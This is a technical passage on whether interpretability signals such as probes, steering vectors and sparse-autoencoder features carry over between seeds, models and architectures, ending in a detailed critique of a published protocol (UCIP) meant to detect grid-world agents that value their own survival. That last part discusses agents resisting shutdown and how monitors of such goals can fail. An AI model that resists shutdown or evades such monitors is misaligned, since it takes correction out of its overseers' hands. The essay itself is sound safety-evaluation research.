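One can compute the same statistic in several encoders without a map between them, and without labels unless the result is an AUC. Altman did this when comparing two models fitted to the same agents' records. The comparison didn't involve transferring a probe between the models, and it doesn't show what either encoder has in common with the agents' internals.

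A signal's formula has to mean the same thing in each encoder. "The entropy of the first four of eight units" has no obvious counterpart in an encoder with ten units. "The entropy of half the units" does, but it can reach 4 bits with eight on-off units and 16 bits with thirty-two, so a fixed threshold would not be comparable between the two encoders. A researcher could instead rank the agents by the signal's value in each encoder and compare only the rankings, but would need to decide in advance whether a high value counts for or against the property.

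Some statistics avoid the problem of choosing units. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists several that researchers compute separately for each representation and then compare. One is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe where the activations lie. It stays the same under every change listed in the table of measures. But an AUC computed from it could still differ between encoders, because the encoders may keep different information about the same records.

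## What happens when signals are carried to other seeds, models and architectures?

The smallest way to change an encoder is to retrain it from a different random seed. For a sparse autoencoder, this means fitting a new dictionary to the same activations of the same model. If a feature then disappears, the cause is the dictionary, because the model hasn't changed.

### The same dictionary, trained again

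Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained four such dictionaries on PolarBERT, a transformer that works out the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. Some pulses are flagged as more likely to be noise. In each dictionary of 1,024 features, the researchers looked for one feature that responds to bright, clean events with few flagged pulses, and another that responds to events dominated by flagged pulses. A candidate had to separate the two kinds of event on new data, and still do so after the researchers matched the events for nuisance variables such as pulse count, total charge and direction.

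| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-event feature: AUC | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Lowest AUC after matching | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Passes every usable control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged-event feature: AUC | 0.840 | 0.748 | None found | 0.753 |
| Lowest AUC after matching | 0.854 | 0.715 | – | 0.731 |
| Passes every usable control | Yes | No | – | No |

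The clean-event feature passed in three of four runs and narrowly failed in the fourth, so counting passes exaggerates the differences between runs. The flagged-event feature passed only in the first run. All four dictionaries reconstructed about 99.4% of the variance in the activations, so this common measure of quality did not reveal that the flagged-event feature was fragile.

The broader pattern was more consistent than either feature. Every dictionary contained more than 100 features whose activity fell steadily as the share of flagged pulses rose, and more than 100 whose activity rose. In every run, removing the clean-event feature changed the error in PolarBERT's predicted direction by less than 0.05 degrees. Another feature's average activity rises with brightness, but it is nearly useless for telling bright events from dim ones. Removing it increased the error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees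 across the runs.

### Stable subspaces and unstable directions

Four runs give only a rough idea of how often a feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. After ten times as much training, about 8% of features were still in this unstable group.

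Other studies found very different rates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with two dictionaries of 3,072 features in which 94% of one dictionary's features had a match in the other. The dictionaries differed in size and came from different experiments, so the figures don't conflict, but neither describes the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders in general. Reproducibility also depends on how a dictionary enforces sparsity. In GPT-2, replacing a fixed limit on the number of active features with a penalty on their total activity cut the share of unstable features to 0.3%, but it also worsened reconstruction, reducing the variance explained from 89% to 83%.

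Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features in GPT-2 damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

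A feature can also vanish while the information around it stays. Suppose one run learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second run learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

These are also at right angles to one another and have length 1. The largest cosine between a feature of the first run and one of the second is 2/3, which is below 0.7, so no feature reappears. Both sets still span the same space, so a claim about that space would survive the new seed, even though a claim about any single feature would fail.

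Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the main directions among one dictionary's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another's. They then built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though some in real models may have other causes.

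Agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs started independently. Shi and colleagues describe a type of dictionary that was stable across runs because every run began from the same fixed starting point. When the runs started independently, dictionaries of this type were no more stable than others.

### From a small model to a larger relative

Retraining a dictionary tests the tool used to find a signal, but testing whether the model's signal is general requires a second model. Testing a fixed probe or steering vector on that model also requires a learned map between the two models.

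Models from one family are the easiest case because they usually share a developer, a tokeniser and much of their training text. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma-2-2B answer in a chosen language, then carried them to Gemma-2-9B. The carried vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and lost nearly all of their effect for others, so an average over languages would describe few of them.

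*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map from the models' unembedding vectors, without recording any activations. A model has one unembedding vector for each item in its vocabulary and uses these vectors to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. Steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models could steer the 8-billion-parameter one, and in most cases the trends were similar to the original vector's. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) found that steering Gemma-9B worked better with a vector first rewritten as coefficients of dictionary features than with the smaller model's activations mapped across directly.

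### Reading and steering across families

Sadeghi and Becker carried both probes and steering vectors between models, so their study can show which transfers better, unlike studies that carry only one. They tested all six directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Probes computed afresh in the target models had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUC above chance (0.5), which puts their AUCs at roughly 0.87 to 0.94.

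The steering vectors carried over less well than the probe. Each vector was the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. A carried vector had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons.

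Part of that gap comes from the scale. AUC cannot exceed 1, so two good probes can have similar AUCs even if one separates the classes much better. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same variance, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66, and an AUC of 0.90 to 1.81. A probe that drops from the first to the second keeps 85% of its above-chance AUC but only 68% of its separation. On this scale the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, which still beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. By the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand, however, nine comparisons were inconclusive, and all twelve draw on the same three models. The result is a tendency, and some of the loss in steering may come from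 imperfect maps.

Even within a single model, the direction that best reads a signal may not be the one that best steers the model. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between class averages did. A probe that transfers well to a second model is therefore weak evidence that its direction would control that model.

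Results for a third concept, whether a model knows the answer to a question, raise doubt about what the carried probes detect. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models factual questions and labelled a question "unknown" to a model if none of six attempts gave the right answer. Probes for "unknown" kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUC when carried to another model, while steering kept 30% to 79% of its effect on uncertain errors. But the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer (a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A carried probe could do well by detecting something about the question, such as an obscure subject, rather than what the model itself knows. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test refusal. The usual refusal direction is also a difference between averages, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether it transfers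 as truthfulness does.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares the carried vector with the target model's own vector and a random one. It also adds a useful control, a second map fitted after shuffling the pairing of concepts between the two models. If vectors carried by the shuffled map steered the target equally well, the correct pairing could not explain the transfer.

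### Networks built on different principles

"Cross-architecture" can describe modest differences, as with Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, which compared two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Recurrent networks and state-space models differ more from transformers. They store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state that they update with each token, whereas a transformer's attention can access every earlier position. A signal defined on attention heads, like the synergy ranking of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, has no direct counterpart in a network without attention heads.

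The 2019 study of large populations of recurrent networks found that similarity measures grouped the networks by architecture. The geometry of the activations varied with the architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points, the states at which activity stops changing, was often the same. A signal defined by distances between activations could therefore fail to transfer between two of these networks that solve the task in the same way.

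Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) that identified corresponding dictionary features in language models with different architectures. Some features therefore recur across architectures, but a match does not show whether both networks use the feature for the same purpose.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data, objectives and even modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If a strong form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could expect many signals to carry over from one capable model to another.

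Much of the evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with a vision model processing the images and a language model the captions. For each pair, Huh and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model and computed the share that appeared in both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, but this trend depended on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes the original paper's remark that CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality.

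Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike without being so. The first is width. Suppose two networks' activations are unrelated, with d independent Gaussian units of equal variance in each, and a researcher compares them on n examples. Their CKA is then about

d / (n + d)

Two unrelated networks score about 0.5 with 1,024 examples and 1,024 units, and about 0.89 with eight times as many units. Real activations give lower scores because they vary more in some directions than in others, but the baseline still rises with width. The expected overlap of nearest neighbours between unrelated networks is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n examples, whatever the width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 examples, this is about 0.01.

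The second distortion comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of passing some threshold by luck, at least one would pass 76% of the time for the 12-layer models and almost always for the 32-layer models. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

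Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once. They shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and recompute the highest score. Repeating this gives a distribution of scores for unrelated data. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. An observed score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each kind of similarity correlated with the language model's ability.

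| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours survived. The models increasingly place the same examples close to one another, though a further test found no agreement in the distances between these neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

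Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the examples. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 pairs to a million and found that the link between language ability and alignment with vision became much weaker. A likely reason is that the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may be any other animals among 1,024 images, but are very similar dogs among a million. Coarse agreement about topics would then be enough only on the small set. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but that alignment between vision and language remains well below alignment between two models of the same modality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks possible criteria for agreement by strictness, places shared neighbours near the bottom, and argues that the training procedure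 and objective determine which criteria separately trained models meet reliably.

These results do not show whether a particular latent signal will transfer. As with CKA, two networks can score almost perfectly on shared neighbours even if a faint signal in one is absent from the other. A probe with a fixed threshold also needs the networks to agree on distances, and that agreement did not survive.

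### What untrained networks already contain

Gröger and colleagues' shuffled baseline represents networks with nothing in common. Two untrained networks given the same inputs usually have a lot in common. Suppose each network is a single layer that multiplies the input x by a matrix R of m rows, with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1/m. Averaged over random draws of R,

(Rx)·(Rx′) = x·x′

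so a wide random layer roughly preserves the similarity of every pair of inputs. Two such layers with different weights therefore have nearly the same similarity matrix, and their CKA is close to 1, far above the score for shuffled examples. Neither has learned anything. A claim that training makes networks converge needs a comparison with untrained networks of the same design. This matters most when both models receive the same text. It matters less for images and captions, where the two inputs share no pixels or words.

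Preserved similarity also explains why probes can decode some properties from random networks, as in the earlier examples with digits and film reviews. Suppose a sentiment probe has an AUC of 0.90 in each of ten trained models and 0.85 in their untrained versions. Most of its success then reflects what these architectures preserve of any text, and only the 0.05 difference needs an explanation that involves training. The probe's success in all ten models is therefore weak evidence of a universal representation of sentiment.

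Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and it is harder to spot because somebody names their features afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. These dictionaries could get high scores on an automated test of whether a written description of a feature predicts when it is active. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which human annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit of BERT or a random direction, and in random sets of sentences. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for units, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets. The random directions still belonged to a trained model, so this result concerns how people name directions and doesn't isolate the effect of training.

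Some tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. One is reproducibility, as the share of features that returned in nearly every run was much smaller in the random GPT-2. Tests against known facts also help. Shi and colleagues report a large gap between trained and random transformers in how well dictionary features capture the state of a chess board, which a program can check exactly. The random model did better than the trained one on another common score, which measures how selectively a probe is disrupted when features are removed. That score is relative to the accuracy of each model's own probes, which starts much lower in the random model, so it doesn't show that random networks have cleaner features.

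### Shared data or shared structure

Even if a signal beats the untrained baseline in every model, the models may agree because they learned from much the same text. For example, if most public writing about deception contains nervous language, several language models could represent deception and nervousness along one direction, and a probe that transfers between all of them could still miss lies told calmly.

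Comparing vision models with language models partly protects against overlap in training data, since a model trained only on images shares no text with a language model. But CLIP, one of the vision models in Gröger and colleagues' comparison, was trained on images with captions. Even image collections without captions reflect what people choose to photograph, which is related to what they write about.

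To separate the two explanations, a researcher must vary the training data and the design independently. They would train several models from scratch, apply one model's probe to the others, and measure what share of its above-chance AUC it keeps. These invented figures show how the results might look.

| Second model | If shared data explain the agreement | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same design, new seed | 95% | 95% |
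| Same data, different design | 90% | 90% |
| Different data, same design | 50% | 90% |
| Different data, different design | 45% | 85% |

The third row is the informative one. Comparing published models mostly tests the second row, because their developers draw on overlapping collections of public text. Two random halves of one collection wouldn't count as different data, since both would contain the same regularities. The sources have to differ in the correlations that might produce the signal, but both must contain the property. A new probe in the second model can check whether its source does.

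A researcher can also create the difference by editing the training text. For example, one could make deceptive characters speak calmly and honest ones nervously in the text used to train half the models, leave the other half's text unedited, and test every probe on new passages in which honesty and calm vary independently. If the probe's direction changes to match the edit, the original signal seemed general only because of a pattern in the training text.

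## What do the three tests show about one published signal of self-preservation?

The entropy signal that earlier sections used as an example comes from Altman's Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP). Altman calls agents that value survival for itself Type A and agents that need it to get something else Type B, and defines each by what it maximises:

Type A: the expected sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the agent is alive

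Type B: the expected sum of γᵗ × (reward at step t)

The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. Altman hopes the protocol, after further validation, could also help researchers judge whether an AI system's survival matters morally.

### The protocol and its reported results

The agents move around a ten-by-ten grid for 100 steps, and the main experiment uses 30 trajectories of each type. Seven features record the agent's position, action and reward, a safety signal, a goal signal, and whether the agent is still alive at each step. A quantum Boltzmann machine (QBM), an encoder with eight hidden units, learns to model these records. It borrows only the mathematics of quantum physics and runs on ordinary computers. The usage example in Altman's *Persistence Signal Detector (UCIP)*, the code repository for the paper, trains the encoder on all time steps pooled together, so training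 uses neither labels nor the order of the steps.

For an input v, the encoder gives a density matrix ρ(v), the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution over the states of the hidden units. Altman puts units 1 to 4 in part A and units 5 to 8 in part B, averages out part B to get ρ_A(v), and computes

S(v) = −Tr[ρ_A(v) ln ρ_A(v)]

Altman calls this the entanglement entropy. The gap Δ is the mean entropy for Type A agents minus the mean for Type B agents. He hypothesizes that Δ is positive because he takes higher entropy as a sign of tighter coupling.

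The full protocol classifies a trajectory as Type A only if S exceeds 1.9657 and three other measures exceed fixed thresholds: the mutual information between the inputs and the hidden units, the persistence of the encoding's main directions over time, and the stability of those directions under added noise. Two filters also reject agents that merely move in cycles.

Altman reports a gap of 0.381, an accuracy of 100% and an AUC of 1.0. A permutation test on a separate rerun gave p < 0.001. He also varied α, the weight that agents place on survival, from 0 to 1 and found a correlation of 0.934 between α and mean entropy. Among the encoders he compared, only the QBM had a positive gap.

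He also reports many of the protocol's limits. Agents designed to mimic Type A produced false positives in 40% to 75% of cases, and high-entropy control agents did so in 40%. The gap nearly vanished on a larger grid, and the encoder failed in a second environment without retraining. The main experiment has fewer than a third of the trajectories that his own standard for deployment requires. He concludes that the protocol is a first step and not a detector ready for use, and he does not claim that a high score reveals a wish to survive. The three tests raise further problems, starting with whether the statistic measures coupling at all.

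### Unit partition: the printed equation has no coupling

The fourth version of the paper gives the encoder's Hamiltonian, the matrix of energies that determines the state of the hidden units, as

H(v) = −Σⱼ [aⱼ(v)σⱼᶻ + Γσⱼˣ], with aⱼ(v) = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼvᵢ + cⱼ

(The paper writes hⱼ for σⱼᶻ.) The number aⱼ is the field on unit j, the push that the input gives the unit towards "on" or "off". The term with Γ, which Altman sets to 0.5, mixes the two states. The state of the hidden layer is then

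ρ(v) = e^(−βH(v)) / Z(v)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β is also 1.

Every term in this sum involves one hidden unit, and no term contains a product such as σ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ, which would make one unit's energy depend on another's state. Terms for different units commute, so the exponential of the sum splits into a product of exponentials:

ρ(v) = ρ₁(v) ⊗ ρ₂(v) ⊗ … ⊗ ρ₈(v)

Once the input is fixed, the hidden units are therefore independent. The entropies of independent units add, so if sⱼ is the entropy of unit j, then for any division of the units into A and B

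I(A:B) = Σ_A sⱼ + Σ_B sⱼ − Σ_all sⱼ = 0

The mutual information is zero across all 127 bipartitions, not just the published one. The printed state is a product state, so it also has no entanglement. Altman uses "entanglement" as shorthand for non-separability, but this state is fully separable. He also compares the statistic with the Φ of integrated information theory, and for this state the loss across every cut would be zero.

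This independence is a known property of such machines. Amin, Andriyash and colleagues introduced them in *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* (2016) and gave the same form of Hamiltonian for a version without connections between hidden units. They chose that restriction because fixing the inputs then leaves the hidden units uncoupled, so a simple formula gives each unit's average exactly.

The published statistic is therefore s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, the thermal entropy of four separate units. To calculate sⱼ, note that a single unit's energy matrix has eigenvalues −D and D, where

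D = √(aⱼ² + Γ²)

With β = 1, the unit is in its lower-energy state with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−2D)), and its entropy is

sⱼ = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is largest when the field is zero. Then D = 0.5, p = 0.731 and sⱼ = 0.582, so four units can have at most 2.33 nats. Stronger fields lower the entropy:

| Size of the field on each unit | Entropy of one unit (nats) | Entropy of four units (nats) |
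|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.582 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.33 |

In this equation, a high value means that the recorded features barely push the hidden units either way. Altman instead interprets it as a sign of a tightly integrated survival goal. The published threshold of 1.9657 corresponds to a field of about 0.5 on each of the four hidden units. The protocol's separate mutual-information criterion doesn't measure integration either, because it compares the inputs with the hidden units rather than one half of the hidden units with the other.

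This analysis covers the printed equation, and the released code may differ from it. The paper's text refers to "coupled hidden units", so the code could include a term that the equation lacks. With such a term, the state would no longer be a product, and the published numbers could contain some real dependence. A reader can check this in quantum_boltzmann.py, where the repository's guide places the encoder, by seeing whether the Hamiltonian multiplies the matrices of two different hidden units. The reported averages don't rule out a coupling term. With eight hidden units, the class means in the hidden-size, survival-weight and corridor experiments all fall below 2.33, as the equation requires, but a coupled model could also produce values in that range.

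The equation also casts doubt on one of the limits that Altman reports. He computes the state exactly for up to ten hidden units and uses an approximation beyond that, because the full matrix for twenty units has about a million rows. The approximation gave an entropy of 0.0000 for both types of agent at 12, 16 and 20 units. But if the units are independent, the entropy of a layer of any size can be computed without the full matrix, by adding up the single-unit entropies. The total is above zero unless the fields are extremely strong, so for the printed model, the collapse beyond ten units comes from the approximation. *Density Operator Expectation Maximization* (2025) uses the same independence to train a related machine with 6,272 units in its quantum layer.

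### How another split could reverse the gap

Since the entropy is a sum over units, so is the gap:

Δ = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄

where dⱼ is the mean of sⱼ for Type A agents minus its mean for Type B agents. The other four units have differences of their own, and nothing in the equation requires them to have the same sign. The paper doesn't report the eight differences, so suppose that dⱼ is 0.095 for each of the first four units and −0.080 for each of the last four. The published split gives 4 × 0.095 = 0.380, almost exactly the reported gap. Other groups of four units would give these results:

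| Units taken from the first four | Number of such groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 16 | −0.145 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.320 |

In this invented case, 17 of the 70 groups reverse the sign, and more than half give a gap too small to meet Altman's criterion of 0.05. The 35 balanced splits give 70 groups because each half is counted separately, since the two halves can give different answers. Reporting the entropy of part B instead of part A would have changed the result from 0.380 to −0.320 for the same split. That couldn't happen with entanglement in a pure state, where both halves always have the same entropy.

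The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so renumbering them could change the result to any value in this table. Adding up all eight units would avoid this problem because it requires no split, but the total still wouldn't measure coupling. In the example, the total is 0.06 whatever the order.

### What averaging over inputs would add

The printed definition computes an entropy for each input and then averages the entropies. A researcher could instead average the states first and compute the mutual information of the result:

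ρ̄ = average of ρ(v) over inputs, and I(A:B) = S(ρ̄_A) + S(ρ̄_B) − S(ρ̄)

Mutual information measured across inputs can be above zero even when it is close to zero for each input. Suppose that half of the inputs push units 1 and 5 strongly towards "on" and the other half push both strongly towards "off". For any single input, each unit's state is nearly certain, so the units have almost no mutual information. Across all the inputs, the two units almost always agree, and their mutual information approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

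Such a result would show that the same features of the record drive both halves of the encoder. This statistical dependence would be real and could differ between types of agent. But it would come entirely from variation in the input, because the halves are independent once the input is fixed. It also could not exceed the information that either half carries about the input. An average of product states is never entangled, so this quantity would need a different name and new results.

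### Intervention: identical records must give identical scores

UCIP's encoder sees only recorded trajectories. Section 3.2 of the paper also describes the input v as binarised, so each of the seven features is either on or off and there are at most 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. For a trained encoder, the gap is then

Δ = Σᵥ [P_A(v) − P_B(v)] S(v)

where P_A(v) and P_B(v) are the shares of inputs from each type of agent that have the pattern v. The encoder supplies the 128 values of S, and the agents affect the result only through how often each pattern occurs.

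If both types of agent produce the same distribution of trajectories, every bracket is zero and so is the gap, apart from sampling noise. Altman motivates the protocol with this case, writing that the two types can be indistinguishable from their behaviour. He proposes to look for the difference in the latent structure of their trajectories, but an encoding of a trajectory cannot contain a difference that the trajectory lacks.

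The reported gap therefore shows that these Type A and Type B agents behaved differently. The encoder may detect differences too subtle for a person watching the agents to notice, which would be useful, but the differences may also be obvious. Suppose S is 2.2 when an agent is on a safe square and 1.4 when it isn't, and Type A agents spend 80% of their time on safe squares compared with 40% for Type B. The gap would then be (0.8 − 0.4) × (2.2 − 1.4) = 0.32, and counting the time spent on safe squares would give the same information.

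The protocol's perturbation tests do not solve this problem. One adds random noise and measures how stable the encoding is. The agent has already acted by then, so this tests the encoder and the record. Another compares the original trajectories with counterfactual ones from a modified environment. If the agents run again in that environment, this is an intervention on their surroundings and a better test, but it still does not change their objectives.

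The results of that second test are also not specific to survival goals. After the perturbation, the mean entropy of the latent distribution rose from 0.474 to 0.572 for Type A agents and fell slightly, from 0.356 to 0.346, for Type B. It also rose, from 0.558 to 0.600, for agents that moved at random and had no goal to protect. Altman notes that every class of agent showed the signal of anticipation he expected before the perturbation.

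The experiment that varies α comes closest to an intervention on the agent, because it changes how much the agent's objective depends on survival and then collects new trajectories. This is good evidence that the objective affects the score. But the objective can only affect the score through the agent's behaviour, and the experiment doesn't compare the entropy with simpler measures of that behaviour.

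A more informative intervention would offer agents a reward for accepting shutdown, so that the two objectives could lead to different actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a Type B agent expects a reward of 1 at every step while it survives. Staying alive is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent should refuse an offer of 5 and accept one of 15. A Type A agent counts only the steps it survives, so by Altman's definition it should refuse any offer. The agents would need to know about the offer, through training or planning, because otherwise a refusal might only be a habit.

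The researcher could compute the entropy from trajectories recorded before the offer and test whether it predicts who accepts. It can't distinguish between agents whose earlier trajectories have identical distributions. The new evidence would come from the agents' choices, which anyone could read without an encoder. If the agents were neural networks, the researcher could also erase information about survival from their activations, let them act again, and see whether both the score and their choices change.

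### Encoding: different encoders, different statistics

Altman's main evidence that the QBM matters is that other encoders fail on the same kind of data. The encoder most similar to the QBM is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which the printed equation reduces to when Γ = 0. The RBM had a gap of −0.083, an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000. An AUC of 0 means the scores separate the two types perfectly but in reverse order, so a rule that called low scores Type A would have classified every trajectory correctly at a suitable threshold.

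The reversed sign would matter if theory predicted a positive one, but the baselines did not use entropy. Altman compared five models in another experiment and measured each one differently:

| Encoder | Statistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| QBM | Entropy of half the hidden units | 0.241 |
| RBM | Mean activation of the hidden units | −0.052 |
| Autoencoder | Mean activation of the narrowest layer | −0.001 |
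| Variational autoencoder | Mean of the latent averages | −0.018 |
| Principal components | Mean projection | −0.760 |

The sizes of these gaps are not comparable because the scales differ. Most of the signs also mean little. A principal component is a direction in which the data vary, and the opposite direction describes the data equally well. Reversing all the components would turn −0.760 into 0.760. A researcher can also swap the labels "on" and "off" for an RBM's hidden unit and adjust the weights to match, which reverses the unit's contribution without changing the model of the data. Entropy has an advantage here because it depends only on the size of the field, so it stays the same when the labels are swapped. But the RBM has an entropy too, and using it would have been a fair comparison.

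The quantum term also seems unlikely to make much difference. A single hidden unit's entropy falls steadily as the field gets stronger, both without the quantum term (Γ = 0) and with it (Γ = 0.5). At a field of 1, the entropy is 0.365 nats without the term and 0.317 with it. Given the same fields, one unit would therefore rank all inputs identically in both models. The order can change when the entropies of several units are added, and the two models may learn different weights, so only an experiment can show how much the results would differ.

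The test on a transformer has a similar weakness. Altman wrote the trajectories out as text and passed them through DistilGPT2, a small language model, without further training. He then averaged the final activations over the text and over units to get one number for each class. The difference between the classes was −0.011. He calls this a limited null result and doesn't claim that transformers lack the signal. The result is very little evidence about whether they have it, because averaging over units removes most of what a probe could use. If a two-unit layer had activations (1, 0) for Type A and (0, 1) for Type B, the average would be 0.5 for both, yet a linear probe would separate them perfectly.

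### A new environment and a threshold that doesn't travel

Altman also applied the grid-trained QBM to a corridor of 50 squares with a safe zone at one end and a fatal zone at the other. The gap was −0.035, which he reports as a failure to transfer. He describes it as close to zero, but the entropies in the corridor hardly varied. Their standard deviation was 0.020 for survival agents and 0.006 for instrumental ones. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, then

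AUC = Φ(−0.035 / √(0.020² + 0.006²)) ≈ 0.05

where Φ here is the normal distribution function. By this estimate, the signal did not disappear in the corridor. It separated the agents well in the wrong direction, as the RBM did on the grid.

The gap also varies widely between experiments that sound alike. With a ten-by-ten grid and eight hidden units, it was 0.0375 in the hidden-size experiment, 0.241 in the comparison of encoders, 0.381 in the main experiment and 0.863 in the grid-size experiment, a 23-fold range. Altman attributes part of the variation to the number of trajectories and the length of training. That is reasonable, but it means the size of the gap depends on how the encoder was trained as well as on the agents. Every experiment used the same random seed, 42, so the paper gives no estimate of how much the gap varies with the seed alone. In the grid-size experiment, the gap fell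 from 0.863 to 0.232 on a twenty-by-twenty grid and to 0.0025 on a fifty-by-fifty grid.

The average entropies vary even more than the gaps, which is a serious problem for a fixed threshold of 1.9657.

| Experiment | Mean entropy, survival agents | Mean entropy, comparison agents | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-size experiment, 8 units | 1.955 | 1.918 | Both below |
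| Survival weight α = 1 compared with α = 0 | 0.835 | 0.596 | Both far below |
| Corridor | 2.225 | 2.260 | Both above |

All 11 means in the survival-weight experiment are below 0.87. Even at α = 1, where survival is the only objective, the threshold is about three standard deviations above the mean, so nearly every agent would fail the entropy criterion. In the corridor, the instrumental agents and the random agents (mean 2.257) would both pass it easily, though they might still fail the protocol's other criteria.

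The survival-weight experiment's correlation of 0.934 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it was calculated from 11 means, each over 20 trajectories, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual trajectories. The reported standard deviations range from 0.25 to 0.43, while the means differ by at most 0.28. If those are standard deviations across trajectories, the correlation between α and the entropy of a single trajectory is only about 0.27, so α accounts for about 7% of the variance. A normal approximation gives an AUC of about 0.71 for separating trajectories at the lowest α from those at the highest, far below the 1.0 of the main result. The means rise with α, and Altman is right that this is more than a threshold effect. But a protocol that classifies individual trajectories also requires their individual scores to differ.

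### A like-for-like retest

A fair comparison needs a statistic that every encoder can supply. One option is to start from qⱼ, the probability that hidden unit j is on for a given input. In the RBM this is (1 + tanh aⱼ)/2. In the QBM it follows from the formula of Amin and colleagues for the unit's average:

qⱼ = ½[1 + (aⱼ/D) tanh D]

For an autoencoder whose hidden activations lie between 0 and 1, the researcher can use the activations as probabilities. The researcher can then compute the entropy of half the units at each time step from these probabilities and average it over a trajectory. The result corresponds closely to the published statistic. The two differ in the QBM, where a unit with no field has an entropy of 0.693 by this definition and 0.582 by the original one, so the researcher should report the original as well.

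The second statistic would be the mutual information between the two halves, which is the quantity the hypothesis concerns. At each step, the probabilities of the 2⁸ = 256 joint states are products of the qⱼ and 1 − qⱼ. The researcher would average these over the steps of a trajectory to get one joint distribution, then compute the mutual information from it. As a null, the researcher would pair part A's probabilities with part B's from a different stretch of the same trajectory. This comparison shows how much apparent dependence arises by chance with only 100 steps per trajectory.

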